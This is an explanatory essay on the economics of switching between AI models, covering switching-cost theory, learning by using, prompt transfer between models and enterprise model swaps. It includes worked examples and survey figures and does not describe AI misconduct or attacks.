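# Switching costs between AI models and their effects on safety competition and oversight

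## Switching costs and learning by using: the economics

A switching cost is what a customer loses by changing supplier, beyond any difference in price or quality. The loss can be time, money, data, skill or attachment. Economists have measured switching costs for bank accounts, mainframe computers and breakfast cereal, and they now arise with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A provider is a company that develops a model and sells access to it, and a deployer is an organisation that builds the model into its own work or products. Deployers and private users learn how to phrase requests to their particular model, write standing instructions for it and connect it to their files. When they move to another model, they lose part of that work.

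The size of the loss affects safety as well as price. Customers who cannot easily leave have little leverage over a provider whose model gives bad advice or leaks their data. A regulator that orders an unsafe model off the market forces everyone who works with it to switch, and the higher the switching costs, the harder the order is to give. On the other hand, a provider that does not fear losing its customers next month may find it easier to delay a release for testing. Economists developed most of the theory for ordinary goods, long before chatbots, and some parts of it apply to AI models better than others.

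### What customers lose when they move

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say a switching cost arises when a customer has invested in one seller and must repeat that investment to switch to another. The investment can be in equipment, setting up a relationship, or learning to use the product.

An insurer whose staff use an AI model to sort claims and draft letters would face several switching costs if it changed providers. The staff have learned which instructions the model follows loosely, where it tends to invent a policy number and how much background it needs. Learning the habits of a new model is a learning cost. The provider also stores past conversations, saved preferences and uploaded documents, which the insurer would leave behind unless it had portability, the ability to take data, settings and history to another provider in usable form. There would be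 integration work too, because the insurer's programmers have built a harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions and controls which tools it can use, and they would have to adjust and retest it. The contract may add prepaid credits or a volume discount that lapses if the insurer leaves. Some of the staff may also have grown attached to the model. Farrell and Klemperer allow for such psychological costs, and cite social psychologists' finding that people shift their preferences towards products they have already chosen.

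Contract costs, unlike the other switching costs, are transfers from the customer to the supplier. When an airline passenger gives up frequent-flyer miles, the airline keeps what the passenger loses, so society as a whole is no poorer. The week a claims clerk spends relearning, by contrast, is a loss to society. Learning costs also differ in that the customer incurs them only once. Someone who has learned both model A and model B can switch between them at no further cost, whereas a customer who must return rented equipment and sign new papers incurs those costs with every switch.

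Switching costs are hard to measure because a customer who stays may face a high switching cost or may just prefer the product. The estimates that Farrell and Klemperer collected vary widely. American households that changed breakfast cereal behaved as if the change cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand in the data. The estimate for Norwegian bank loans was about 4% of the loan, with some evidence that it was higher for small borrowers. US government agencies buying mainframe computers in the 1970s tended to return to their existing vendor, even after the analyst accounted for other reasons that vendor might suit them.

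Switching to a rival is worthwhile for a customer only if *a* × *T* > *s*, where *a* is the rival's advantage per month (better output, lower price, or both), *T* is the number of months the customer expects to enjoy it, and *s* is the switching cost. Economists use the term lock-in when a better or cheaper rival exists but its advantage is too small to cover *s*. Lock-in is a matter of degree, because a large enough *a* would make switching worthwhile for any customer.

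The rule assumes that customers do the calculation, but many do not. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) used records from a large payment card network to study the months in which subscribers' cards were due for replacement, when a subscription ended unless the subscriber actively renewed it. Cancellations jumped in those months. The paper estimated that the friction of cancelling, whether from inattention or a real switching cost, roughly doubled sellers' revenue from a given set of initial subscribers. Forgetful customers and locked-in ones look the same from the outside, but they need different remedies, because a reminder would be enough only for the forgetful ones.

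### Bargains first, higher prices later

The older part of the theory deals with how sellers respond to switching costs, and most of it goes back to the economist Paul Klemperer. Its core is a two-period model, which Farrell and Klemperer present in its simplest form. Two identical firms sell to one customer, who buys one unit in each period. Neither firm can commit in advance to its second-period price. Suppose a unit costs 10 to produce in either period and switching firms costs the customer 6.

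In the second period, the rival cannot charge less than 10 without making a loss, and switching would cost the customer another 6. The firm that made the first sale can therefore charge just under 16 and keep the customer, for a profit of about 6. Both firms anticipate this profit in the first period, so they compete for the customer until the price falls to 4, which is 6 below cost. The customer pays 4 and then 16, for a total of 20, the same as two units would have cost with no switching cost. More generally, if *c* is the cost of a unit and *s* is the switching cost, the prices are *c* − *s* and then *c* + *s*, which add up to 2*c*.

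In the simplest case, then, lock-in does the customer no harm over the whole relationship. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) treats how far fierce competition for new customers can replace ordinary competition in every period as the field's central question, and concludes that it usually falls short. Low prices followed by high ones distort what people buy. If a manufacturer sells a printer below cost and makes the money back on ink, customers buy a fancier printer than they need and then print too little. Customers who foresee the later high price also respond less to today's discount, which gives firms less reason to offer one. And some of the money spent on winning customers goes into marketing that has little value to anyone. *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1987) goes further, arguing that once customers are attached, firms may charge cartel prices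 without ever communicating, although the prospect of those profits makes them compete hard for market share while the market is young.

Free chatbot accounts and cheap student plans look like the low initial prices firms use to lock in customers before charging them more. They could also have other explanations, since people cannot judge a model without trying it and a free trial is the obvious way to let them.

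In Klemperer's account, switching costs cause problems because contracts don't fix future prices or quality. A provider can therefore exploit locked-in customers either by charging more or by spending less on the product at the same price. A chatbot subscriber, for example, has no contract that fixes how carefully the provider will test next year's version. Whether lock-in leads providers to skimp on safety or to invest in it is a question for the formal models of safety investment.

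Pricing also depends on whether a seller can tell old customers from new ones. A firm that negotiates each contract can offer new customers a bargain and charge existing ones more, but a firm with one public price list has to compromise. The larger its installed base, meaning the customers it already has, the more it gains from a high price and the less it cares about winning new ones. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. It helps entrants, because a small entrant can undercut the incumbent and win people who have never used either product. Winning the incumbent's existing customers is much harder, and an entrant that needs them to reach a workable size may never get there. A new AI provider whose selling point is caution would likewise find first-time users easier to win than settled ones.

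### Why moderate switching costs can lower prices

In the two-period story the second period is the last. Real firms seldom know when the last period is, and this turns out to matter. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, built a version with no final period, in which customers do sometimes switch. Their shopper compares brands by a score:

*U* = *δ* − *αp* + *γL* + *λε*

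Here *δ* is the brand's general appeal, *p* is its price and *α* is the weight the shopper puts on price. *L* is 1 for the brand the shopper bought last and 0 for the others, so *γ* is what the shopper gives up by switching brands. The last term represents whim, with *ε* drawn at random on each shopping trip and *λ* setting how much these draws count.

If *λ* is zero, the brands are interchangeable and switching costs make the market less competitive, as the older view holds. The firm that has the customer charges more than its cost, but if it charges too much more, a rival will pay the customer to switch and earn the money back in later years. This limits the extra it can charge each period to (1 − *β*)*γ*, where *β* is the weight firms put on next period's profit. If *λ* is above zero, tastes differ and change over time, and the average price first falls as the switching cost grows, then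 rises as it grows further. In one of the numerical cases, the customer stayed with the same brand with probability 0.77 and still paid less on average than with no switching cost.

Small switching costs can lower prices while large ones raise them because firms have two motives when they set prices. A firm wants to harvest the customers it has, which pushes its price up, and to invest in customers it could keep later, which pushes its price down. When the switching cost is small, the harvesting effect nearly cancels out across the market, because the firm that has the customer charges a little more and its rival charges a little less to make up for the trouble of moving. The investment effect does not cancel out, because both firms gain more from holding the customer next time and so both cut their prices. As the switching cost grows, customers switch less often, the rival's discount attracts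 hardly anyone, and the harvesting motive outweighs the investment motive. Dubé and colleagues tested this explanation by making the firms in their simulation care only about the present. In their main version, the dip in prices vanished, and prices rose with the switching cost from the start.

Dubé and colleagues then asked whether real switching costs fall in the range where prices drop. From a panel of 2,100 households in a large Midwestern city between 1993 and 1995, they used data on 354 that bought refrigerated orange juice and 444 that bought margarine. If a household tried a brand during a temporary price cut and kept buying it after the price went back up, they took this as a sign of a switching cost rather than taste. They estimated the cost at 15 to 60% of the product's price, and at that level simulated prices were lower than without switching costs. In the published version,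 *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2009), prices were up to 18% lower, and they did not rise even when the switching cost was about as large as the price itself.

Later theory has narrowed the result without overturning it. Arie and Grieco, in *Who Pays for Switching Costs?*, found that low switching costs give firms a short-term reason to cut prices, even if they ignore future customers. Fabra and García, in *Dynamic Price Competition with Switching Costs*, studied a market that one firm dominates at first. That firm charges more and gradually loses market share. Switching costs slow the loss and, if the firms are unequal enough, also raise prices in the meantime. Once the firms are of similar size, switching costs make competition fiercer. They advise regulators to worry about switching costs only in concentrated markets.

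For telephone service, unlike orange juice, the evidence links lower switching costs to lower prices. Two studies that Dubé and colleagues cite found that prices fell after customers gained the right to keep their number when they changed companies. The telephone and orange juice findings can both hold if losing a phone number was a large switching cost, beyond the range where switching costs lower prices. It therefore matters whether changing AI models is more like changing orange juice brands or losing a phone number, which depends on how much of what people learn about one model is useless with the next.

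### Learning by using

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg named "learning by using" in *Inside the Black Box* (1982). Economists already used "learning by doing" to describe how a factory makes a product better and more cheaply as it makes more of it. In learning by using, as Nemet (2008) summarises the distinction in *Innovation for a Low Carbon Economy*, users also raise a product's productivity by changing how they operate it as they gain experience. Rosenberg's main example was the aeroplane. Airlines could learn only through years of service how long an engine would safely run between overhauls. Nemet looked for the effect in the share of full capacity that California's wind turbines delivered over the years.

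Users keep some of what they learn from using a product, and some of it reaches the maker, who improves the design. Mukoyama, in *Rosenberg's "Learning by Using" and Technology Diffusion*, models the second process: the producer learns from users' experience, the machines improve at a roughly exponential rate, and the improvement draws in more users. Both kinds of learning occur with AI. An office can discover how to get reliable summaries out of a model, and a provider can study its users' complaints to train a better successor. Only the first kind creates a switching cost. The second gives a provider with many users a better product and so an advantage over rivals, but it does not penalize users for leaving.

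What the user learns has to be divided once more, and a distinction from labour economics is useful here. Gary Becker's *Human Capital* (1964) separates general training, which raises a worker's output at any employer, from specific training, which raises it only at the employer who provides it. Becker concluded that an employer will not pay for general training, because the worker can take it to a competitor, but that both sides have reason to share the cost of specific training, which has value only while the worker stays.

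The division between general and employer-specific skills carries over well to AI models. General skills help with any model, and include knowing how to break a large task into parts, how to state what a good answer would contain, and when to check a figure against its source. Model-specific skills include knowing that a particular model omits the last item of a long list, or follows an instruction better at the end of a prompt than at the beginning. Only the model-specific skills make it harder for a user to switch. A provider that runs courses in general skills also prepares its customers to use competitors' models.

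Skill that is specific to one tool can keep even a well-informed user from switching to a better one. A firm may fully understand the newest technology and still prefer an older, less efficient one because it has already invested in equipment and know-how for the older one. *Competitive Diffusion* (1993) gives this as the usual explanation for why producers of the same good use different technologies. Staying is rational for such a firm because it is cheaper, given what the firm has already learned.

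The debate over whether learned habits can permanently lock in a whole market has centered on the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David argued in 1985 that typists and offices settled on QWERTY early, for reasons that had little to do with its merits, and kept it even though a later layout by August Dvorak was faster. He cited US Navy trials in which retraining paid for itself within days. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's layout was poor. The behavior of employers supports their reply, since it is strange that so few retrained their typists if doing so paid for itself that quickly. Klemperer's argument doesn't depend on which layout was faster. In the 1800s there was clearly some chance that a better keyboard would come along, but nothing could have persuaded the typists of the day to wait for it, so the market never properly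 tested the choice of QWERTY. Typists' own habits were also only part of the reason QWERTY lasted. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew them, a mutual dependence that economists call a network effect. Someone who uses a chatbot alone has the habits without most of that dependence.

### A worked example

Suppose a worker who starts with an unfamiliar AI model produces 100 units of work a month, and practice raises this to 120 over six months. Of the 20 units gained, 14 come from general skill that carries over to any other model, and 6 come from skill specific to this one. A worker who moves to an equally good rival therefore starts at 114 and climbs back to 120 as the new model becomes familiar. The shortfall is 6 units in the first month, then 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 21 units.

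The table gives the running total, month by month, of what the worker has gained or lost by moving, for three different rivals.

| Months since the move | Equally good rival | Rival better by 2 units a month | Rival better by 10 units a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −4 | +4 |
| 2 | −11 | −7 | +9 |
| 3 | −15 | −9 | +15 |
| 4 | −18 | −10 | +22 |
| 5 | −20 | −10 | +30 |
| 6 | −21 | −9 | +39 |
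| 8 | −21 | −5 | +59 |
| 10 | −21 | −1 | +79 |
| 11 | −21 | +1 | +89 |

A rival model that is better by 2 units a month makes up for the time spent relearning only in the eleventh month, while one that is better by 10 is ahead from the first month, and the worker hardly notices the relearning.

The figure of 21 depends on a guess that 14 of the 20 units carry over. With this six-month fade, the total loss is three and a half times the number of units that do not carry over. It would be 70 units if nothing carried over, and 3.5 if all but one unit did. Researchers have only begun to measure the share that carries over.

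Even a modest loss of output can be worth far more than the price of the product. If each unit of work is worth $50, a loss of 21 units comes to $1,050, or about fifty times a $20 monthly subscription. That ratio is far outside the range that Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi found for orange juice and margarine, which is a reason for caution about applying their optimistic result to AI models. A rival that gave its model away for a year would offset less than a quarter of the loss, so better output is a more effective way to win such a customer than a price cut.

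Faster progress can make switching worthwhile even when the worker's habits stay the same. Suppose two equally able providers each release a new model once a year, six months apart. If the best available model improves by half a unit a month, the newer model is always 3 units ahead and keeps that lead for six months, until the other provider's next release. Switching gains the worker 18 units in total, less than the switching cost of 21, so the worker stays. If progress is twice as fast, the lead is 6 units and switching gains 36, so the worker moves. When the first provider takes the lead again, the worker can return at no switching cost, provided the old habits still suit its new model.

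Often they will not suit it, and this loosens lock-in further. If a provider's new version behaves differently from its old one, customers who stay also have to relearn, and relearning that they would face either way gives them no reason to stay. But whether fast progress frees a customer depends on how large a gap it opens between providers and how long that gap lasts. If the two providers keep the doubled pace but release twice as often, three months apart, the lead shrinks to 3 units for three months. Switching then gains the worker 9 units but loses 15 to relearning over the same three months, so the worker stays after all. Providers that advance quickly but in step can therefore keep their customers.

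### Safety as a reason to move

So far, "better" has meant better for the customer, which covers only part of safety. User-facing safety protects the customer from harms such as wrong advice or leaked data. Third-party safety protects other people, for instance from a criminal who uses the model to plan an attack on a hospital's computers.

User-facing safety counts in this calculation like any other quality. If a rival model makes fewer errors and saves the worker 2 units a month of checking and repair, the middle column of the table applies, and the worker recovers the switching cost in the eleventh month. The worker therefore has a reason to switch, but has to notice the difference first, which is hard when the harm is rare.

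Suppose a rival model is equally useful and differs only in being much harder for criminals to misuse. For an honest worker, the monthly advantage of switching is zero, so the running total falls to −21 and stays there. This is true however many attacks the safer model would prevent, because the benefit goes to people who are not party to the purchase. Economists call such an effect an externality; smoke and noise are the usual examples. If the model's safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests, the total keeps falling.

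Making switching easier does not fix this. Even if the 21 units fell to zero, with perfect portability and a model that needs no relearning, the worker would still have no reason to switch. Lock-in makes matters worse mainly for people who want to act on a small preference. A user willing to give up 5 units of work for strangers' safety would choose the safer model at the outset, but would not switch to it after six months with the other one.

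Courts and public bodies can give customers a motive to switch that the calculation leaves out. If a court holds a deployer liable for what its model helps others to do, or a public body refuses to buy from a careless provider, the customer bears part of the loss to strangers. The worker in the example would switch only if that part were worth more than 21 units.

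## What people relearn when their model changes

The worker in the example above fell 6 units short of 120 in the first month with a new model and took six months to recover. The shortfall and the recovery time were both guesses. Researchers have tried to estimate the real figures in several ways, but most of their results don't separate general skill from model-specific skill.

### Knowing when to trust a model

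One of the earliest experiments showed that a more accurate AI can make its users worse off. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, hired workers online to label 150 box-like objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, which was right 80% of the time, or press a button that always gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one lost 16, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average. Workers could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. Its errors followed a rule, such as misjudging every blue square.

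The correct labels were random, so workers could not get better at the sorting itself and could learn only Marvin's habits. This makes the experiment an unusually clean measure of model-specific skill, but it also means the experiment cannot show how much general skill people also have.

Halfway through, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Some workers got a version that made only a subset of the old errors, such as those on small blue squares, and they earned more. Others got a version that made new errors. Their scores dropped below those of workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, then levelled off as they learned the new pattern.

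The payoffs explain how a better adviser can reduce earnings this much. A worker who knows the old rule perfectly earns 3.2 cents per object, and perfect knowledge of the new rule would bring 3.4, so the update adds at most 0.2 cents per object. If the worker keeps applying the old rule and all the new errors fall where the worker trusts Marvin, the worker accepts 80 answers out of 100, of which 65 are right and 15 wrong. That earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents, or 0.2 cents per object. Out-of-date knowledge of a model can therefore be worse than none, since someone who knew nothing and accepted every answer would earn 1 cent per object.

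The task was artificial, the researchers deliberately set a high penalty for errors, and the workshop paper doesn't give the number of participants. Still, the same team found that ordinary retraining does produce new errors. In experiments also reported in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), they trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, using more data for the second model in each pair. The second model was more accurate overall, but it got right between 40% and 76% of the cases that the first had got right. When the researchers added a penalty for new errors to the training, this share rose, at first with little loss of accuracy.

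How much customers must relearn after an upgrade is partly up to the provider. But when a provider makes its own upgrades easier to adapt to, it also increases lock-in, because switching to a competitor becomes harder by comparison.

Later work has dealt mostly with whether users notice a change at all. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes the same drop and recovery after updates, and argues that users who cannot see what has changed may defer to a new version because it is the newest. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which people often kept trusting an AI after an update made it worse. Marvin's users saw the result of every decision immediately, but users in other jobs may not. If a claims clerk handles 20 claims a day and the AI makes a particular error once in 200 claims, the clerk would encounter that error about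 every two weeks, and would learn from it only if someone caught it.

### Knowing how to ask

People also learn how to phrase requests to a model. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured this with image generators in December 2023. They showed each of 1,893 people a target picture and asked them to write at least ten prompts to reproduce it as closely as possible. They randomly assigned people to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its stronger successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with a language model silently rewriting the prompts, and did not tell them which version they had.

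People using DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on the similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the gain, and the rest came from how DALL-E 3 users had changed their prompts. The DALL-E 3 users' prompts brought no reliable benefit when run on DALL-E 2.

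This result is easy to overstate because it is half of a small gain and nobody in the experiment changed models. A person who kept using their old prompts after an upgrade would have done no worse than before, but would have missed half of the improvement. The relearning was also quick, with the median participant finishing in 22 minutes. It is unclear how much of it was specific to the model. More detailed prompts should help with any image generator strong enough to use the detail, so part of the "adaptation" was probably general skill that people had no occasion to use with DALL-E 2. Jahani and colleagues warn that people who tune their habits too closely to one version may find it harder to adapt to the next, but their one-session experiment could not test that.

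Later image studies suggest that prompt improvements often carry over to other models. *ConceptMix++* (2025) found that prompts tuned for one image model usually beat the original prompts on other models, and *PromptEvolver* (2026) found the same for prompts moved to two other generators.

Software can help phrase a user's prompt if it first asks what the user wants. Rewriting prompts without telling users removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage in the 2023 experiment, because the rewriter added details that the target picture lacked. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested a system that helps users work out what they want. Of the 128 people in the analysis, 35 used image generators at least weekly. With the ordinary interface, these frequent users rated their results at 19.7 on average, against 17.6 for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance.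 With the new system, both groups averaged about 21.8. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, but if the result holds, software that helps users work out what they want can replace months of practice.

Training can also teach people skills specific to one model. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), professional developers spent an hour with an AI tutor and raised the quality score of their prompts from 63 to 72. Years of programming experience barely predicted the starting score (a correlation of 0.11). The tutor taught a general skill, but the same model with the same instructions evaluated prompts during the tutoring and graded them in the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly.

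### Do long-standing users succeed more often?

Experiments last an hour or less, so the best evidence on learning over months comes from the providers' own records. Anthropic (2026), which develops Claude, sampled 1 million conversations from one week in February for the March report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude. The conversations came from the Claude website and its interface for developers. Those of people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else's, as judged by Claude itself. Comparing people only within the same narrow task cut the gap to 3 points, and adding controls for model, country and type of use brought it to 4.

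Practice may explain why longer-term users succeed more often, as Anthropic suggests, but so may selection. The controls do not rule out selection because they compare different people on the same task, not the same person over time. Suppose half of all new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and half in 80%, and nobody ever improves. If half of the weaker group gives up within six months, the remaining users will average about 73%, 3 points above the newcomers' 70%. Anthropic acknowledges that its data exclude people who left and that early adopters may be more technical. It expects to separate these effects better over time.

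Even if practice accounts for the whole gap, the figure does not show which skill people practised. The comparison counts experience from when someone opens a Claude account, so a "new" user may already have used ChatGPT for two years. If such users arrive with most of the skill they need, the comparison understates the value of general experience. One hint that the skill outlasts a single model is that the longer-standing users had all signed up before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, three months before the sample. Whatever they knew had therefore either carried over to the newer model or been relearned within weeks. None of this work follows experienced users from one provider to another, so it does not show whether the skill would also survive a move to a rival.

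Some of what looks like skill with AI is knowledge of the job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and reports that the more users knew about the subject at hand, the more work Claude did per instruction. A tax specialist who changes models keeps their knowledge of tax.

### Moving a prompt to another model

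Prompts are easier to study than people because a researcher can run the same prompt, unchanged, on a different model and see what happens. This isolates the model-specific part of the wording.

In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) took prompts for programming problems from OpenAI's GPT-4o and ran them on o3, a stronger model from the same company, first unchanged and then after an automatic translation. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on five standard tests.

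| Test | GPT-4o | o3, old prompt | o3, translated prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 |
| MBPP | 79.8 | 77.9 | 80.4 |
| APPS | 12.0 | 32.7 | 36.4 |
| xCodeEval | 37.0 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| CodeContests | 5.5 | 48.6 | 56.4 |

On the three hard tests at the bottom, the old prompt produced about four-fifths of the improvement. On the two easy ones, where GPT-4o had little room to improve, it produced a small gain on one and a small loss on the other. The old prompt's shortfall ranged from 3% of the translated prompt's score on MBPP to 14% on CodeContests. The example's guess of 5% is near the low end of that range.

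Moving to a weaker model hurt performance far more. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.7% of HumanEval problems with GPT-4o's prompt and 79.9% with a translated version of it. A customer who has to leave the best model in a hurry ends up with a weaker model and a prompt meant for a different one.

The translation software first searches for the best prompts for each model on a set of practice tasks. A strong language model then compares the pairs, summarizes how the two models' prompts differ, and uses that summary to translate prompts for new tasks. Wang and colleagues developed the method, so they had some incentive to find a large problem for it to solve.

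*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller loss on commercial data. It used 128,000 labelled examples from a large shopping catalogue, where the model had to extract facts such as a shirt's colour. With text input alone, reusing the old prompt word for word lowered F1, an accuracy measure on which every model scored in the seventies, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. The meaning of the instructions carried over reliably, but formatting rules and other conventions that differ between providers did not. Automatically translated prompts matched those written by experts and took 2 days of human work instead of 60. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, the translated prompt raised the cost of each call from 5 cents to 16, for an improvement of 0.6 points.

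Other tests differ on whether a borrowed prompt helps or hurts, partly because their baselines differ. *PromptBridge* compares it with a prompt tailored to the new model, which a borrowed one seldom beats. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a one-sentence instruction to find the best move. Of 49 transfers between models, 31 improved the share of puzzles solved, 16 reduced it and 2 made no difference. The prompt tuned for a small model called Jev helped all seven other models. The prompt tuned for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven others worse. Prompts fitted closely to one model seem to transfer less well, and Flash Lite's best prompts consisted mainly of worked examples, with little general advice about chess.

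*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) had less encouraging results. It gave models prompts tuned for other models and found that their accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by 1.4% on average, though they still gave the same answer as before on about 90% of the items. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama and GPT-4.1 as well, though by less. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut prompts down to the minimum that each of six models needed. Most of the shortened prompts worked on the other models, but one made for a Qwen model failed on all five others.

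These figures probably overstate what a person would lose, because a person who gets a bad answer rephrases the question, while a fixed prompt keeps failing in the same way. The figures apply best when nobody is checking the answers, as when a company's software sends the same instruction thousands of times a day.

### Is the model-specific part shrinking?

There is a good argument that it is. If a model understands a badly worded request, knowing its preferred wording is worth less. Jahani and colleagues put this into a formula in which the quality of the result is

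*Q* = 1 − *e*^(−*θsx*)

where *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* the user's skill and *x* the effort spent on the prompt. If each unit of effort costs *k*, the best choice of *x* gives a quality of 1 − *k*/(*θs*). Take *k* = 0.1 and two users with skills of 0.5 and 1. With a model of capacity 0.5 they reach 0.6 and 0.8. With a model of capacity 1 they reach 0.8 and 0.9, so doubling the model's capacity halves the gap between them. The experiment agreed in direction, since weaker performers gained somewhat more from DALL-E 3.

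Jahani and colleagues say that a better model leads people to put more effort into their prompts. The formula implies this only while *θs* is below about 2.7 times *k*, a limit the paper doesn't discuss. Beyond that point, the best level of effort falls as the model improves. The longer prompts of 2023 may have been written when models were still below that point.

The transfer tests partly support this argument. In the catalogue study, translating the prompt raised scores by about 1.4 points on Amazon's mid-range Nova models, but by only about half a point on its strongest Nova model and on Claude. In the chess study, automatic tuning brought no significant gain on the two models that started out strongest, but the third strongest gained more than any other, so strength alone doesn't predict the gain. Software around the model can also offset some of the mismatch between prompt and model.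 When Wang and colleagues moved GPT-4o's prompts to Llama inside a system of four cooperating agents that plan, write and debug code, the score fell by 5 points, compared with 22 for the single prompt.

A counterargument is that people now hand over whole jobs. Anthropic (2026) found in the June report of its Economic Index that a typical chat producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical Claude Code session producing one contained a single human prompt. A user who writes one prompt has less wording to get right but fewer chances to notice a misunderstanding, and must know beforehand which parts of the job the model can do unsupervised. Marvin's users had to learn the same skill, but with less at stake in each decision.

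Users also leave stored memory behind, though it is data more than skill. Some systems personalise a model with "soft prompts", strings of numbers fitted to one user. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues point out that upgrading the underlying model makes these prompts obsolete, and they propose a way to migrate them without full retraining. Notes in ordinary language should be easier to transfer, since a new model can at least read them.

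On balance, knowing how to phrase prompts for a particular model looks like a small part of model-specific skill, quick to rebuild and increasingly handled by software. Knowing when to trust the model is harder to replace, because better wording does not reveal where a new model fails. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) swapped the model underneath an AI agent and measured how often the agent complied after testers had put it under pressure. It complied 97.1% of the time with Google's Gemma and 93.8% with a Chinese model, GLM. That 3.3-point difference roughly doubles the failure rate, from about 3 in 100 to 6, but a user would have to watch some 600 such cases with each model to be reasonably sure of detecting it.

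## Companies replacing the model inside working software

A company that changes the model inside a working system has to find the new model's mistakes before its staff or customers do. Many companies send their requests through a gateway, software that sits between their applications and the model providers, so an engineer can replace the model by editing one line of code. The harder task is adapting everything the engineers had fitted to the old model.

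### What the company has to redo

Suppose the insurer that uses an AI model to sort claims and draft letters wants to change providers. Its engineers would start by adapting the prompts to the new model. Translation software can do much of this work, as it did in the shopping-catalogue study.

The engineers next turn to the harness, which passes on instructions, controls tools, manages how much text the model sees, reads the output and handles failures (Taboga, 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*). Any of these functions can depend on how the old model behaved. If it always put the claim number on the first line, the programmers may have written code that looks for it there, and a new model that opens with a sentence of explanation will break that code. The engineers also have to set up credentials and access rules again for every database the model can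 reach.

If the insurer fine-tuned the old model, meaning it trained the model further on its own past claims, it still has those claims but has to repeat the training on the new model.

The engineers also need new tests. Their test suite is a set of sample claims with known right answers, and they probably collected many of the samples from the old model's mistakes. A new model can pass every test and still fail on claims that the old one never got wrong, much as Marvin's update produced errors in places where workers had learned to trust it. The engineers may have to run both models side by side for a while to find out what to test.

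Lawyers and security staff also have to approve where a new provider stores the claims, who can read them, and who is liable if they leak. Taboga notes that banks, hospitals and public bodies need such assurances before they can buy. Upgrading to a newer model from the same provider avoids most of this step but can still require all the others.

Some of what the insurer has built up sits on the provider's servers, and the cache is a small part of that. When an application repeatedly sends the same long instructions, the provider can store them in processed form. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that reusing this stored text costs far less than processing it afresh. A different model cannot use the cache. Suppose the instructions and case file cost 30 cents to process the first time and 3 cents each time after that. A ten-step task then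 costs 57 cents with one model and 84 cents if the software changes models halfway. That is a good reason not to switch mid-task, but the extra cost ends once the new model has its own cache.

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, accumulate notes on past cases, half-finished jobs and permissions, and a provider that runs the agent for the customer may hold all of these. VentureBeat's *Claude's next enterprise battle is not models, it's the agent control plane* argues that a model is easier to swap than an agent runtime, the system that keeps an agent running. Messer (2026), in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network*, sees a precedent in Oracle's databases. Any database can run the standard language SQL, but Oracle added its own extension, PL/SQL, and companies wrote decades of business rules in it, so leaving Oracle meant rewriting those rules. Messer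 is an entrepreneur with AI businesses to promote, but this kind of lock-in is familiar in software.

### How long a swap takes

In October 2026 the technology news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. It asked whether their company had replaced the model in software already in use during the past 12 months while keeping the application around it. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall 2026) reports that 47% said yes. Of those, 70% said the swap took a few weeks or more of engineering beyond changing the model itself, and 36% said it took more than a month. Another 13% said it took almost no effort.

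For 55% of the companies that had swapped models, the new model did at least as well as the old one. The other 45% either had to rework the application after performance dropped or went back to the original model. VentureBeat combined those two outcomes in its figure, although reworking an application and abandoning a swap mean different things for lock-in.

The percentages are rough. An earlier round of the same survey, in June, had 101 respondents, and VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* describes the samples as self-selected. If the October round was about as large, some 47 people described a swap, and chance alone could put the true figure behind the 70% anywhere from 57% to 83%. The 70% also excludes companies that expected a painful swap and never tried one. The question covered both moves to a rival provider and upgrades within one provider's range,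 which are probably easier.

A customer can switch back to its old model only while that model is available. A customer that has ruled out the old model, as the Pentagon did with Claude, has to make the new one work.

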